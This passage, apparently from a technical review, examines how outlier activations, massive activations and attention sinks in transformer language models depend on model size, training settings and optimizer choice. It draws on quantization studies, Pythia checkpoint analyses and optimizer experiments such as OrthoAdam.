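At the other end of the scale, OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B are almost identical in size but respond very differently to quantization. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, compared them while testing a method that shifts part of the outliers' size from the activations into the weights. The table gives average accuracies without that method, at 16 bits and then at 8 bits:

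| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit, one scale | 8-bit, one scale per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 71.6% | 32.3% | 31.7% |
| BLOOM-176B | 68.2% | 64.2% | 67.4% |
| GLM-130B | 73.8% | 26.9% | 26.7% |

(GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University, took a partly different set of tests, so only the changes within its row are meaningful.)

Under 8-bit quantization, BLOOM loses 4 points of accuracy with the crudest method and less than 1 point when each token has its own scale. OPT falls to roughly the level of guessing with both methods. Even OPT-6.7B, which is about 26 times smaller than BLOOM, drops from 64.9% to 42.5%. Xiao and colleagues also noticed milder outliers in the first LLaMA models than in OPT and BLOOM.

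Size can't explain the difference between OPT and BLOOM. But the two models differ in architecture, training data, hardware and optimization settings, so comparing them doesn't show what does explain it. Cohere's researchers tried to isolate the effect of the optimization settings.

### The Cohere experiments

For *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Cohere's researchers kept one GPT-style architecture and varied four training choices:

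- Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step, which discourages large values.
- Gradient clipping limits the size of each update by scaling down any gradient above a set length.
- Dropout randomly switches off part of each block's output during training.
- The number format is either fp16 or bf16. Both use 16 bits, but bf16 uses 8 of them for the exponent and fp16 only 5, so bf16 covers a far wider range of magnitudes with less precision.

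Training one 52-billion-parameter model takes about 20 days on 2,048 processor cores, so the researchers couldn't test every choice at that size. They started with 410 million parameters, saw very little damage from quantization, and moved up to 6 billion. They trained each 6-billion-parameter variant from scratch for 75,000 steps, or about 39 billion tokens if every sequence was full length. They then applied vector-wise 8-bit quantization to both weights and activations, and recorded the average relative change across eight tests.

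These are the results for weight decay, clipping and number format, all without dropout:

| Weight decay | Gradient clipping | Format | Change after quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | bf16 | −0.09% |
| 0.001 | None | bf16 | −1.36% |
| 0.001 | Yes | bf16 | +0.41% |
| 0.1 | Yes | bf16 | +0.32% |
| 0.1 | Yes | fp16 | −0.76% |
| 0.01 | Yes | bf16 | +0.77% |
| 0.01 | Yes | fp16 | −1.73% |

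The results are consistent with the researchers' conclusions that weak weight decay makes quantization more harmful, that clipping seems to compensate for it, and that fp16 is worse than bf16. The change from quantization was +0.32% without dropout, −0.27% at a dropout rate of 0.4, and −0.57% at 0.8, although the highest rate also made the model much worse before quantization.

Most of these differences are small enough to be noise, however. Three of the variants in the table scored higher after rounding, one by 0.77%, even though rounding adds no information to a model. The loss with fp16 and strong weight decay was slightly smaller than that gain, at 0.76%. Nearly three-quarters of that loss comes from a single test of 100 questions, on which the quantized model answered 64 correctly instead of 67. The results also list only one training run for each setting.

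The losses of 1.36% and 1.73% are more convincing. In both cases, the largest drop was on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Accuracy there fell from 58.2% to 55.2% with the weakest weight decay, and from 57.3% to 53.0% with fp16 and a weight decay of 0.01. The bf16 model with the same weight decay gained almost 2 points.

The researchers also measured the rounding error directly, which avoids the noise of small tests. At the input to the attention projections in a typical layer, the error was 6.9 times higher in the fp16 variant than in the bf16 variant, and most other layers showed the same trend. The fp16 variant's LayerNorm gains varied twice as much as the bf16 variant's. The spectral norm of its attention weights (the most a matrix can stretch an input vector) was four times higher, so errors in the input could grow more.

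The same measurement in OPT-6B gave a rounding error 27.7 times that of Cohere's best 6B model. Every LayerNorm gain in the OPT-6B that Cohere examined is exactly 1, so a large error doesn't require varying gains, although earlier work attributed the amplification of outliers to LayerNorm gains and the fp16 result seems to fit that explanation.

Cohere's researchers suggest that the difference between fp16 and bf16 comes from numerical stability, since very small numbers round to zero sooner in fp16. They didn't test this explanation. In their setup, fp16 training failed to converge until they computed LayerNorm in 32 bits. They point out that BLOOM-176B used bf16 while OPT-175B used fp16, which may account for part of the contrast between them.

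### Scaling the best recipe to 52 billion parameters

The researchers then combined the most favorable settings (weight decay of 0.1, gradient clipping, no dropout and bf16) and trained models of four sizes to completion. These are their average scores:

| Parameters | Before quantization | After 8-bit quantization | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 59.36 | 58.85 | −0.51 |
| 6B | 72.67 | 72.18 | −0.49 |
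| 13B | 72.83 | 72.59 | −0.24 |
| 52B | 77.31 | 77.39 | +0.08 |

The damage doesn't increase with size. It may shrink slightly, though differences this small could be chance. There is no sign of a sharp increase near 6.7 billion parameters or at eight times that size.

*Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* gives three conflicting figures for the 52B model: an average loss of 0.24%, a loss of 0.26%, and an improvement of 0.08%. The individual test scores support the improvement. All three are close enough to zero that the conclusion is the same whichever is correct.

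On three of the tests (LAMBADA, HellaSwag and PIQA), the 52B model lost 0.01%. Cohere's researchers contrast this with a drop of about 42% for OPT-66B, the OPT model nearest in size, a figure they take from Dettmers and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues added a fourth test and, using a single scale, found an even larger drop for OPT-66B, from 69.5% to 33.1%.

This is the strongest evidence against the claim that size alone makes 8-bit quantization fail, because one large model that quantizes well is enough to refute it. But OPT-66B and the Cohere model come from different organizations and differ in many ways, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the four training choices. Only the controlled 6B runs measure that effect, and in those runs quantization lowered performance by less than 2% even with the worst recipe. Something else must explain most of OPT's collapse, unless the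 recipe's effects grow enormously with longer training or greater size.

### Applying the 2022 rule to Cohere's models

Cohere's researchers also counted outlier dimensions to see whether the number correlates with the damage from quantization. With the original cut-off of 6, they found none in their 6B variants or their fully trained models. They then corresponded with Dettmers about how to adapt the rule.

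In one adaptation, the researchers repeated the original tuning procedure, lowering the cut-off until exactly one coordinate qualified in their smallest fully trained model. This gave a cut-off of 4.2, at which the fp16 variant with weight decay of 0.01 had six outlier dimensions, affecting about two-thirds of layers. The other 6B variants had none, including the one that lost 1.36%.

They also tried a relative cut-off, which counted values more than four standard deviations above the average for their token. These counts didn't track the performance lost to quantization either. The variants with weight decay of 0.1 and 0.001 (both without clipping) had two outlier dimensions each, but one lost 0.09% and the other 1.36%. Of the fully trained models, the 410M had 55 outlier dimensions and the 6B only seven, but quantization reduced their performance by almost the same amount.

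The researchers concluded that these counts don't clearly track sensitivity to quantization. But the variant that lost the most under quantization, fp16 with weight decay of 0.01, also had the most outlier dimensions of any 6B variant under both adaptations. The count may therefore be useful for identifying severe cases but not for ranking mild ones.

Finding no outliers at the original cut-off is still informative, because almost the same rule gave 10 and 25 outliers in the LLaMA2 models of similar size. However, Sun, Chen and colleagues generally used the raw residual stream instead of normalized inputs, so the contrast is suggestive at most.

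### What the results leave open

The Cohere study mainly measures damage from quantization, which is only indirect evidence about outliers. BLOOM-176B performs well after its weights and activations are quantized to 8 bits, but the Cohere researchers cite a loss of 29.5% on LAMBADA when only its weights are rounded, to 4 bits. That method doesn't round the activations, so the damage can't come from rounding outlier activations.

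The study supports the view that training can prevent harmful outlier dimensions in large models, but it doesn't show that training can prevent massive activations. Cohere's 52B model could have massive activations as extreme as LLaMA2's and still pass both tests, because per-token scales confine the damage from a huge value at the first token to that token, and the 2022 rule doesn't count such a value.

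Size may still matter in combination with the recipe. The researchers moved from 410 million to 6 billion parameters because the small models degraded so little. The results are compatible with the idea that a poor recipe does real harm only once a model is large enough, and that Cohere's settings merely suppress a tendency that grows with scale. Testing this would require training the poor recipes at 13 and 52 billion parameters as well, which Cohere didn't do.

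The researchers also did not vary several other possible causes, including the architecture, the training objective and the optimizer. They used AdamW throughout, so their results can't show whether Adam-type optimizers cause outliers, as Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspect.

The length of training may also matter. In Cohere's comparison of fp16 and bf16, the damage from quantization grew as training went on. The three vision encoders that Chavan and colleagues compared all use the same ViT-Base architecture, so size can't explain the trend among them either.

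But the effects of training length are easy to confuse with those of the learning rate, which sets the size of each update and which developers usually lower towards the end of training. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) tracked the damage from quantization through the published checkpoints of several model families. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage rose early in training, stayed roughly level over trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant, and then jumped when the learning rate fell.

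They saw the same jump in their own 160-million-parameter models. Once the learning rate had come down, quantization did similar damage whether the models had trained on about 10 billion or 100 billion tokens. A higher peak learning rate reduced the damage, even when models had similar losses before quantization. Stronger weight decay also helped, as Cohere had found, but it mattered less than the learning rate.

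Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues mainly quantized models to 3 or 4 bits with GPTQ, which rounds only the weights. Their results support the broader claim that training choices affect how well a model of a given size tolerates quantization, but their experiments didn't address whether the learning rate also affects outlier dimensions.

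## How the outliers develop during training in models of different sizes

Developers usually train larger models on more text, so a comparison of finished models mixes the effect of size with the effect of training length. EleutherAI designed the Pythia models to separate these effects (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023). The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all saw the same text in the same order. Each was trained for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens, or 300 billion tokens in total. EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints of each model: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps, and one after every 1,000 steps.

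At step 1,000, the models with 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters have been trained on the same 2.1 billion tokens, so a difference between them can't come from the data. Model size can't explain a change between two checkpoints of the same model.

The separation isn't perfect because the peak learning rate changes with model size, from 0.001 in the smallest model to 0.00012 in the two largest. The learning rate also falls during each run, so a checkpoint at step 20,000 isn't equivalent to a model whose whole training lasted 20,000 steps.

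### The largest activation in nine sizes of Pythia

*Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, by Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, tracks massive activations across these checkpoints and those of a ninth model with 14 million parameters. The researchers ran ten text samples through each model at 37 or more checkpoints and divided the largest value in each layer by the layer's median.

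No model has massive activations before training. By the end of training, the ratio reaches 83 in the 14M model, 2,350 in the 1.4B model and 3,200 in the 12B model. The final ratio increases steeply with model size up to about 1 billion parameters, levels off, and rises again above 6 billion. The second rise starts near the threshold that Dettmers and colleagues reported for outlier dimensions, but only two models are above that threshold, and the ratio is already in the thousands at 1.4 billion parameters.

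The ratio develops differently at different depths. In the first one to three layers and the last one or two, it shoots up, peaks within about 60,000 steps and then declines. In the middle layers, where the ratios are largest, it climbs ever more slowly and is still climbing when training ends. This contrast is clearest in models with at least 410 million parameters. One formula fits both patterns:

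> ratio(t) = A · e^(−λx) · log x + K, where x = γt + t₀

Here t is the training step. The logarithm makes the curve rise at first, and the exponential later brings it back towards K. The curve peaks where λ · x · log x = 1. Because γ converts steps into x, halving γ doubles the number of steps to the peak.

The formula explains 98% of the variance over time on average when its five parameters are fitted separately for each of the 188 layers. But a formula with five free parameters can fit many smooth curves, and the researchers have no theoretical reason for using this one.

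They also tried to predict the five parameters from architectural features alone, such as width, depth and the number of heads. On held-out layers, their best models explained 85% of the variance in K and 66% in λ, but only 48% in A, 45% in t₀ and 6% in γ. Architecture therefore predicts the long-run baseline fairly well, the height of the peak less well and its timing hardly at all. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues suggest that timing may depend on optimization or on the order of the data.

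Even the result for K needs some caution. The data points are layers of just nine models, so a held-out layer probably has neighbours from its own model in the training set, which makes the test easier than predicting K for an architecture outside the training set. In the middle layers, K describes a steady state that nobody has observed, because the massive activations there are still growing when training ends.

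The best predictor of K is the number of attention heads relative to the model's width, and K tends to be higher in models with fewer, wider heads. This may partly be an effect of model size, because the three smallest of the original eight models have one head per 64 coordinates, while all the larger ones have fewer heads for their width. However, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that wider heads produce larger massive activations in otherwise identical 7-billion-parameter models.

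### When attention sinks appear

Even the 14M Pythia model has attention sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counted a head as having one if the first token received more than 30% of the head's attention on average, in sequences of 64 tokens. The percentage of heads that qualify, called the sink ratio, tends to rise with size in Pythia, but the paper found no such trend in the GPT-2, OPT or LLaMA families.

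Attention sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in LLaMA-style models with about 60 million parameters (excluding embeddings), which were trained for 20,000 steps of about a million tokens each to study the onset. By the end of training, 18% of heads had a sink.

Attention sinks seem to form at a similar time in larger models, judging from released checkpoints. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) dates their onset to around step 1,000 in both Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B. The first token's vector becomes unusually long at about the same time, which is consistent with massive activations forming. Pythia-6.9B is 17 times the size of Pythia-410M, so size seems to have little effect on when sinks start. But the checkpoints jump from step 512 to 1,000 and then 2,000, which would hide a difference of a few hundred steps.

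The learning rate could also hide an effect of model size. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, a lower learning rate delayed the sinks and made them weaker, even with extra training steps to compensate. Pythia-6.9B was trained with less than half the peak learning rate of Pythia-410M. If larger size speeds up the onset and a lower learning rate delays it, the two effects could cancel out.

The amount of distinct text also matters. The default run used 5 billion tokens, repeated about four times. When Gu and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed but cut the text to as little as 50 million tokens, the sinks eventually disappeared. They report further evidence that overfitting wasn't the cause. Changing only the batch size had no effect.

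The data and the training objective also determine which token becomes the sink. After training on sequences whose first two tokens were random, 14% of heads had a sink on the second token and 2% had one on the first. When only the first token was random, the sink stayed on the first token. In another run, the first five tokens of each sequence were a prefix that the model could read but didn't have to predict. The sink then formed among those five tokens instead of only on the first, and the massive activations appeared on the same token as the sink.

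### Which coordinates become massive

In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon and colleagues looked more closely at individual coordinates. They trained models with 51, 203 and 380 million parameters for 40,000, 20,000 and 10,000 steps respectively. The smallest was trained on about 2 billion tokens and the largest on only 0.2 billion. They trained the 51M model with two random seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices, such as its starting weights). They also analysed released checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, including runs of the three smallest sizes with different seeds.

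"Stochastic birth" means that chance decides which coordinates carry the massive activations. In the 51M model, the largest value at the sink token is on coordinate 207 with one seed and 263 with the other. In three runs of Pythia-410M, the three coordinates with the largest values are 357, 130 and 966 in the first run; 110, 345 and 27 in the second; and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. The layer where the massive activations first appear, the position of the sink token and the number of coordinates involved (one to three) also vary between seeds.

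Coordinate 399 is among the top three in both runs of the 51M model. Two random sets of three coordinates out of 512 would overlap less than 2% of the time, so the match may not be due to chance alone, but a single match is weak evidence.

Within a run, the largest outlier dimensions are settled early. In Pythia-410M, the final top three are already the top three at about step 4,000 and remain so until step 143,000. In the 51M model, the largest outlier changes from coordinate 221 to 308 and then to 207, which stays the largest from about step 5,000. These steps are similar, but the batch sizes differ greatly, so Pythia-410M has read about 8.4 billion tokens by then and the 51M model only 0.25 billion. This suggests that the number of updates matters more than the amount of text, although the two models differ in many other ways.

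### Weight decay and the height of the peak

McClendon and colleagues' experiments show weight decay limiting growth, although their paper's subtitle includes the phrase "weight-decay-driven growth". They took a checkpoint of the 51M model from near its peak and continued training for 8,000 steps on the same batches, once with weight decay and once without. With weight decay and a constant learning rate, the median activation fell by 11%. Without weight decay, it kept rising. With weight decay and the usual decreasing learning rate, it fell by 18%.

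This is good causal evidence about the overall scale of the activations, but weaker evidence about the massive activation, which was noisier and, at a constant learning rate, levelled off instead of falling. The evidence for the massive activation comes from comparing four weight-decay coefficients between 0.05 and 0.4. Stronger decay made it peak earlier and at a lower value. The peak value was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the coefficient, so quadrupling weight decay would roughly halve it. With no weight decay, the activation didn't peak during the experiment.

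A simple balance accounts for the square root. AdamW, the version of Adam with built-in weight decay, updates the weights w that write to a coordinate as follows:

> w ← w − η · (u + λw)

Here η is the learning rate, u is the gradient after Adam's rescaling, and λ is now the weight-decay coefficient. While the coordinate is growing, its size m is roughly proportional to the length of w. The gradient term makes w longer and the decay term makes it shorter. Suppose the outward push weakens as the coordinate grows, in proportion to 1/m, while the inward pull grows in proportion to λm. For some constant c, growth stops when

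> c / m = λ · m, or m = √(c / λ)

McClendon and colleagues chose the 1/m push to match their measured peaks, so matching those peaks doesn't independently test the model. But a push proportional to 1/m also implies that the weights should grow with the square root of training time before decay matters much. They measured the growth directly and found this pattern.

The balance doesn't explain the activation's decline after its peak. At a coefficient of 0.1, the length of w rises from 10.8 to 11.5 while the activation shrinks, and the researchers don't know why.

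The 7-billion-parameter runs by Sun, Canziani and colleagues are consistent with this account. Removing weight decay more than tripled the largest activation, from 3,818 to 12,275. Weight decay therefore limits massive activations in both studies, even though their model sizes differ by a factor of more than 100. The square-root rule can't predict the 12,275 figure because it gives no finite peak when the weight decay coefficient is zero. That figure probably depends on when training stopped. The 7B results also don't include the median, so they can't confirm the causal finding about overall scale.

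More weight decay can shrink massive activations while producing more attention sinks. Adding weight decay of 0.1 increased the sink ratio from 34% to 46% in the 7B model and from 15% to 18% in the models that Gu and colleagues trained. In their models, the ratio reached 41% with a coefficient of 0.5, but at 5 the sinks disappeared and the model barely learned.

Larger massive activations needn't strengthen the attention sinks, because attention heads receive a normalized vector. Once a few coordinates account for nearly all of a token's squared length, tripling them hardly changes that vector. This doesn't explain why weight decay increases the number of heads with sinks.

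### From many large coordinates to a few

"Competitive consolidation" is a slower change that continues long after the leading coordinates are fixed. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000 of Pythia-410M's training, the three largest coordinates at the sink token go from 55% of the vector's squared length to 99%. These three coordinates grow and then decline slightly, while the coordinates ranked below them shrink at different times. McClendon and colleagues also ranked the largest coordinates by size and found that the biggest ratio between neighbours in the ranking rises from about 1 early in training to about 17 at the end.

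A massive activation therefore starts as the largest value in a continuous range, and the gap below it opens later in training. The gap never opens in the 51M model, where the eight largest coordinates all shrink by similar amounts after their peak, ending training at 78% to 89% of their peak size. But the 51M model was trained on less than a hundredth as much text as Pythia-410M, so its smaller size may not be the reason.

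The winning coordinates gain about 2.9 times as much as the others lose, and the total size of the vector rises and then falls, so the coordinates aren't dividing a fixed total, as the word "competitive" suggests. Adam's rescaling helps the whole group of large coordinates withstand weight decay, since the raw gradients are about a hundred times too weak. But the rescaled gradients are similar in strength for coordinates that survive and coordinates that collapse, so the rescaling doesn't explain which ones win.

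The surviving coordinates can partly compensate for one another's removal. At step 16,000, zeroing any one of the top three throughout the network lowers average attention to the first token by 0.004 to 0.015. Zeroing all three lowers it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. An analyst who removes only one coordinate at a time could easily conclude that none matters much.

These results also make the growth curves in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* harder to interpret, because the ratio of the largest activation to the median can rise while the largest activation shrinks. In one layer of the 51M model, the largest activation peaks near step 20,000 and then shrinks, but the median falls so fast that the ratio climbs to about 400 and never turns down. The middle layers of Pythia, whose ratios rise until the end of training, may also contain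 massive activations that are already shrinking. In the 7B runs, doubling the training to 200 billion tokens halved the largest activation.

### The smallest models and the earliest steps

The evidence on how outlier dimensions develop is much less complete than the evidence on massive activations. Macocco and colleagues tracked outlier dimensions in the last layer of Pythia-12B across checkpoints and found that they begin to specialize in predicting frequent tokens during training. Because they tracked only one model size, their results can't show whether outlier dimensions appear earlier or later in larger models.

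The best evidence from small models still comes from BERT. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) describes three versions of BERT-medium, a model with roughly 40 million parameters, each trained from scratch with a different way of dividing text into tokens. All three developed outlier dimensions. In one version, removing coordinate 378 reduced accuracy from 79.2% to 47.4% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. In another, removing the same coordinate reduced accuracy only from 79.6% to 66.9%. The third had outliers at other coordinates, and removing one reduced accuracy by at most 2.4 points. How much a model of this size depends on its outliers can therefore vary widely with how the text is divided into tokens.

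The table gives the smallest model and the earliest onset in the studies covered so far:

| | Smallest model | Earliest onset |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier dimension | BERT-small, with roughly 30 million parameters; among models that predict the next token, the 117M GPT-2 | After about 50,000 steps, in BERT-medium |
| Massive activation | Pythia-14M, if the largest value only has to stand out clearly; it fails the original cut-offs | Around step 1,000, in Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B |
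| Attention sink | Pythia-14M | Around step 1,000 in the same two models; steps 1,000 to 2,000 in a 60M model |

The 50,000-step figure for outlier dimensions comes from BERT, a post-norm model with a different training objective, and is based on LayerNorm parameters instead of activations. Comparing it with the 1,000-step figure for massive activations therefore doesn't show that outlier dimensions develop later. To compare the two, researchers would need to test the early Pythia checkpoints for outlier dimensions, leaving out the sink token.

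The training trajectories are strong evidence that massive activations and attention sinks don't require billions of parameters, because both begin within the first few percent of training in far smaller models. The checkpoint studies do not show whether the spread of outlier dimensions across tokens and layers speeds up near 6.7 billion parameters.

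## Why the outliers fall on single coordinates

Model size and training choices affect how large the outliers grow, but neither explains why they fall on single coordinates instead of spreading over many.

"Privileged basis" covers two claims that are easy to confuse. The functional claim is that a model's predictions depend on its coordinate axes, so rotating its internal vectors and adjusting the weights to match would change its output. The statistical claim is that activations are distributed differently along the axes than along random directions, which shows up as a kurtosis well above 3.

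The functional claim is true inside a feed-forward block because SiLU acts on each entry separately. The rotation argument implies that it is false in the residual stream once the gains are absorbed into the weights, although the statistical claim can still be true there.

Zeroing an outlier coordinate can ruin a model's predictions. This shows that the model depends on whatever lies on that coordinate, but not that whatever lies there must be confined to a single coordinate.

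### Anthropic's rotation experiments

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah investigated why outliers align with single coordinates in their 200-million-parameter model, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates. They began with LayerNorm, the one step in the model's forward computation that obviously treats the axes differently. They replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single learned gain for the whole vector, so it works the same way in every rotated basis. The new model performed equally well, but its activations were just as heavy-tailed, or slightly more so, which ruled out LayerNorm as the cause.

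Rounding was another suspected cause. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that models keep features of different sizes on different coordinates because computers lose precision when they add large and small numbers. In the bf16 format, for example, the representable numbers near 100 are 0.5 apart, so adding 0.2 to 100 still gives 100. A small feature could therefore be lost if it shared its coordinates with a huge one.

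Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested this by applying random rotations to the trained model. With the new normalization, only rounding could make the rotated model behave differently. The rotations tended to raise the loss slightly from about 3.02, but the changes were much smaller than the differences between training runs with different random seeds.

The original and rotated models make almost identical predictions, but only the original has outlier coordinates.

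Rounding could still matter during training, when gradients span many orders of magnitude. The researchers therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations wherever a block reads from or writes to the stream. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation at each point. Both reached essentially the same loss as the baseline, although their loss curves differed slightly during about the first billion tokens.

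| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis in the basis where a feed-forward block reads |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation | Far above 3 | The same basis as the stream |
| Shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | Similar to the model without rotation |
| Independent rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly raised, mainly in early layers |

In the shared-rotation model, the outliers lined up with the axes in which the blocks store their weights. The blocks add their outputs together in the rotated residual stream, which had no outliers, so a need for precision in those additions can't explain the outliers.

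The independent rotations removed nearly all the alignment. In that model, a coordinate at one block's input corresponds to a random direction at every other block's input. Each block may still be slightly biased toward its own axes, but these effects no longer add up along the same axis.

The remaining candidate was Adam, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so depends on the basis in which the weights are stored. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah concluded only provisionally that Adam was the cause. They had ruled out other causes without changing the optimizer itself, and they acknowledged that an unidentified mechanism could also contribute.

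### Why Adam's updates depend on the axes

Plain gradient descent, often called SGD when it uses random batches of data, moves the weights w directly against the gradient g:

> w ← w − η · g

Rotating the weights, training the model with SGD and then rotating the weights back gives the same result as training without the rotation, apart from rounding. Adding momentum, a running average of past gradients, doesn't change this.

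Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient:

> m ← β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g
>
> v ← β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · g²
>
> w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

The square, the square root and the division all apply to each weight separately. The constants β₁ and β₂ control how quickly the averages forget old gradients, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. (The full algorithm also corrects for the averages starting at zero.)

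Suppose a model has two weights with a constant gradient of (1, 0.01). Gradient descent takes a step proportional to (1, 0.01). Adam divides each entry by its own typical size, so its step is proportional to (1, 1). If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes about (0.71, −0.70), and Adam's step becomes proportional to (1, −1). In the original axes, that step is proportional to about (1.41, 0). Adam moves in a different direction only because the axes changed.

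Weight decay and the usual form of gradient clipping scale every entry by the same factor, so they can't by themselves make the outliers fall on single coordinates, though they can change how large the outliers grow.

The two-weight example shows that Adam can favor certain axes, but not why large values would gather on a few of them. Since Adam equalizes the steps, we might even expect it to spread large values out. Kaul and colleagues found that the largest weights in their models act on the same coordinates as the outlier activations, so Adam must have given those weights unusually large updates in total, but it is still not known why.

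### Replacing the optimizer

A direct test is to train the same model with Adam and with SGD. In a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on simple children's stories, Adam raised the kurtosis to more than 100 above the Gaussian value. With SGD and momentum, it stayed close to the Gaussian value throughout training. But SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so this comparison takes a lot of compute for larger models.

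Kaul and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. They removed the biases, used a normalization with one scale for all coordinates, and replaced the softmax in attention with "softmax-1":

> a(t, j) = exp(s(t, j)) / [1 + exp(s(t, 1)) + … + exp(s(t, t))]

The extra 1 lets a head give little weight to every token, so it has less need for an attention sink. With these changes in place, only the optimizer varied:

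| Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
| SGD with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |

RMSProp rescales each weight's gradient as Adam does but has no momentum, and it still produces outliers. SGD with momentum almost eliminates them and gives the lowest perplexity, so their absence isn't simply a sign of poor training. However, the two SGD models trained for eight times as many steps as the others.

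OrthoAdam, which Kaul and colleagues designed, avoids this cost. It assigns a fixed random rotation Q to each parameter matrix and rotates the gradient before running Adam:

> g′ = Q · g
>
> step = Qᵀ · Adam(g′)

OrthoAdam still depends on axes, but these are random and unrelated to the coordinates of the residual stream. It gives each parameter matrix its own rotation, which makes it similar to Anthropic's model with independent rotations, but the rotations happen inside the optimizer and don't change the model's architecture.

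The researchers then trained larger models for longer. The table gives the average kurtosis across layers, leaving out the first token:

| Recipe | GPT-2 60M | GPT-2 130M | GPT-2 350M | GPT-2 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, ordinary softmax | 77.9 | 141.5 | 161.8 | 351.9 |
| OrthoAdam, softmax-1 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

(The paper's text gives 351.0 for the largest baseline.)

These results support both sides of the debate about size. Kurtosis rises with each increase in model size under the usual recipe, but it is close to 3 in the largest models under the other recipe, with the same or slightly lower perplexity. Size therefore seems to amplify an effect that the recipe creates. However, the rise under the usual recipe doesn't isolate the effect of size, because wider vectors allow a higher kurtosis and the models were trained for different numbers of steps.

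The new recipe also made quantization much less harmful. With 8-bit quantization and a single scale for each set of inputs, outputs and weights, the 1.4B model's perplexity rose from 13.44 to 45.05 under the usual recipe but only from 13.33 to 13.45 under the new one.

### Signs that Adam isn't the whole cause

Kaul and colleagues identify adaptive optimizers such as Adam as the main cause of the outlier activations and treat the dominance of the first token as a separate problem. To check this, it helps to separate the effects of OrthoAdam and softmax-1. In each cell below, the first number is the kurtosis at the first token and the second is the kurtosis at all other tokens:

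| Recipe | GPT-2 60M | GPT-2 130M | Llama2 130M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, ordinary softmax | 313.8 / 77.9 | 514.9 / 141.5 | 435.0 / 170.0 |
| Adam, softmax-1 | 105.6 / 81.4 | 175.4 / 144.2 | 208.2 / 181.2 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | 260.8 / 10.6 | 446.4 / 20.2 | 435.8 / 169.5 |
| OrthoAdam, softmax-1 | 7.6 / 7.0 | 10.1 / 7.3 | 4.2 / 6.9 |

The GPT-2 results fit the idea of two separate problems fairly well. Softmax-1 alone reduces kurtosis mainly at the first token, while OrthoAdam alone reduces it mainly at later tokens. This resembles the difference between massive activations and outlier dimensions. But neither change alone removes the first token's outliers, so the two problems aren't entirely independent.

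In the Llama2 model, OrthoAdam alone has no effect. This is surprising because the model uses a single-scale normalization and has no biases, so it has no obvious step that treats the coordinates of the residual stream differently. If the result is right, something other than Adam also aligns the outliers with the axes. The result is worth checking, though, because the Adam and OrthoAdam models trained with ordinary softmax are unusually similar for models trained with different optimizers. They have nearly the same values on every measure, including the largest activation after the first token (1,627 and 1,629).

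The shorter GPT-2 runs also show that changing the optimizer isn't enough to keep the kurtosis low. With OrthoAdam, restoring the ordinary softmax raised the kurtosis from 3.0 to 323.0. Keeping softmax-1 but using an RMSNorm with a separate gain for each coordinate raised it to 380.9, and using LayerNorm raised it to 188.4. With Adam, removing the separate gains lowered the kurtosis only from 230.4 to 140.0. Anthropic's LayerNorm experiment therefore shows that removing the gains isn't enough when Adam remains, not that the gains are harmless.

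In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) found that changing the architecture can also suppress the outliers, even when the model is still trained with Adam. They first trained 130-million-parameter models with several kinds of normalization. Outliers appeared in every model, and kurtosis was highest with a normalization that has no learned parameters.

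They then designed the Outlier Protected block, which has no normalization before its attention and feed-forward parts. To keep training stable, it scales down each part's output before adding it to the residual stream. It also normalizes the queries and keys, which helps keep each token's attention from collapsing onto one position. At 1.2 billion parameters, models with the new block and the standard pre-norm block both reached a perplexity of 13.9, but kurtosis was much lower with the new block, peaking at about 20.

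He et al. measure kurtosis differently from Anthropic and Kaul, so their numbers aren't comparable with the ones above. They first calculate each coordinate's root-mean-square size over many tokens and then compare the coordinates. The result is 1 if all coordinates are equally large.

Their explanation for the effect of architecture involves the similarity between tokens. Take the residual-stream vectors of n tokens, with d coordinates each, and rescale them so that the average squared entry is 1. Then

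> n²d · K + C = S

K is their kurtosis. C is the sum of the squared inner products between different coordinates, taken across tokens, and S is the sum of the squared inner products between all pairs of token vectors, including each vector with itself. As token vectors become more alike, S increases, so K or C must increase too. In the 1.2B pre-norm model, the layer with the most extreme outliers had a peak kurtosis above 1,000 and an average similarity between tokens above 0.8.

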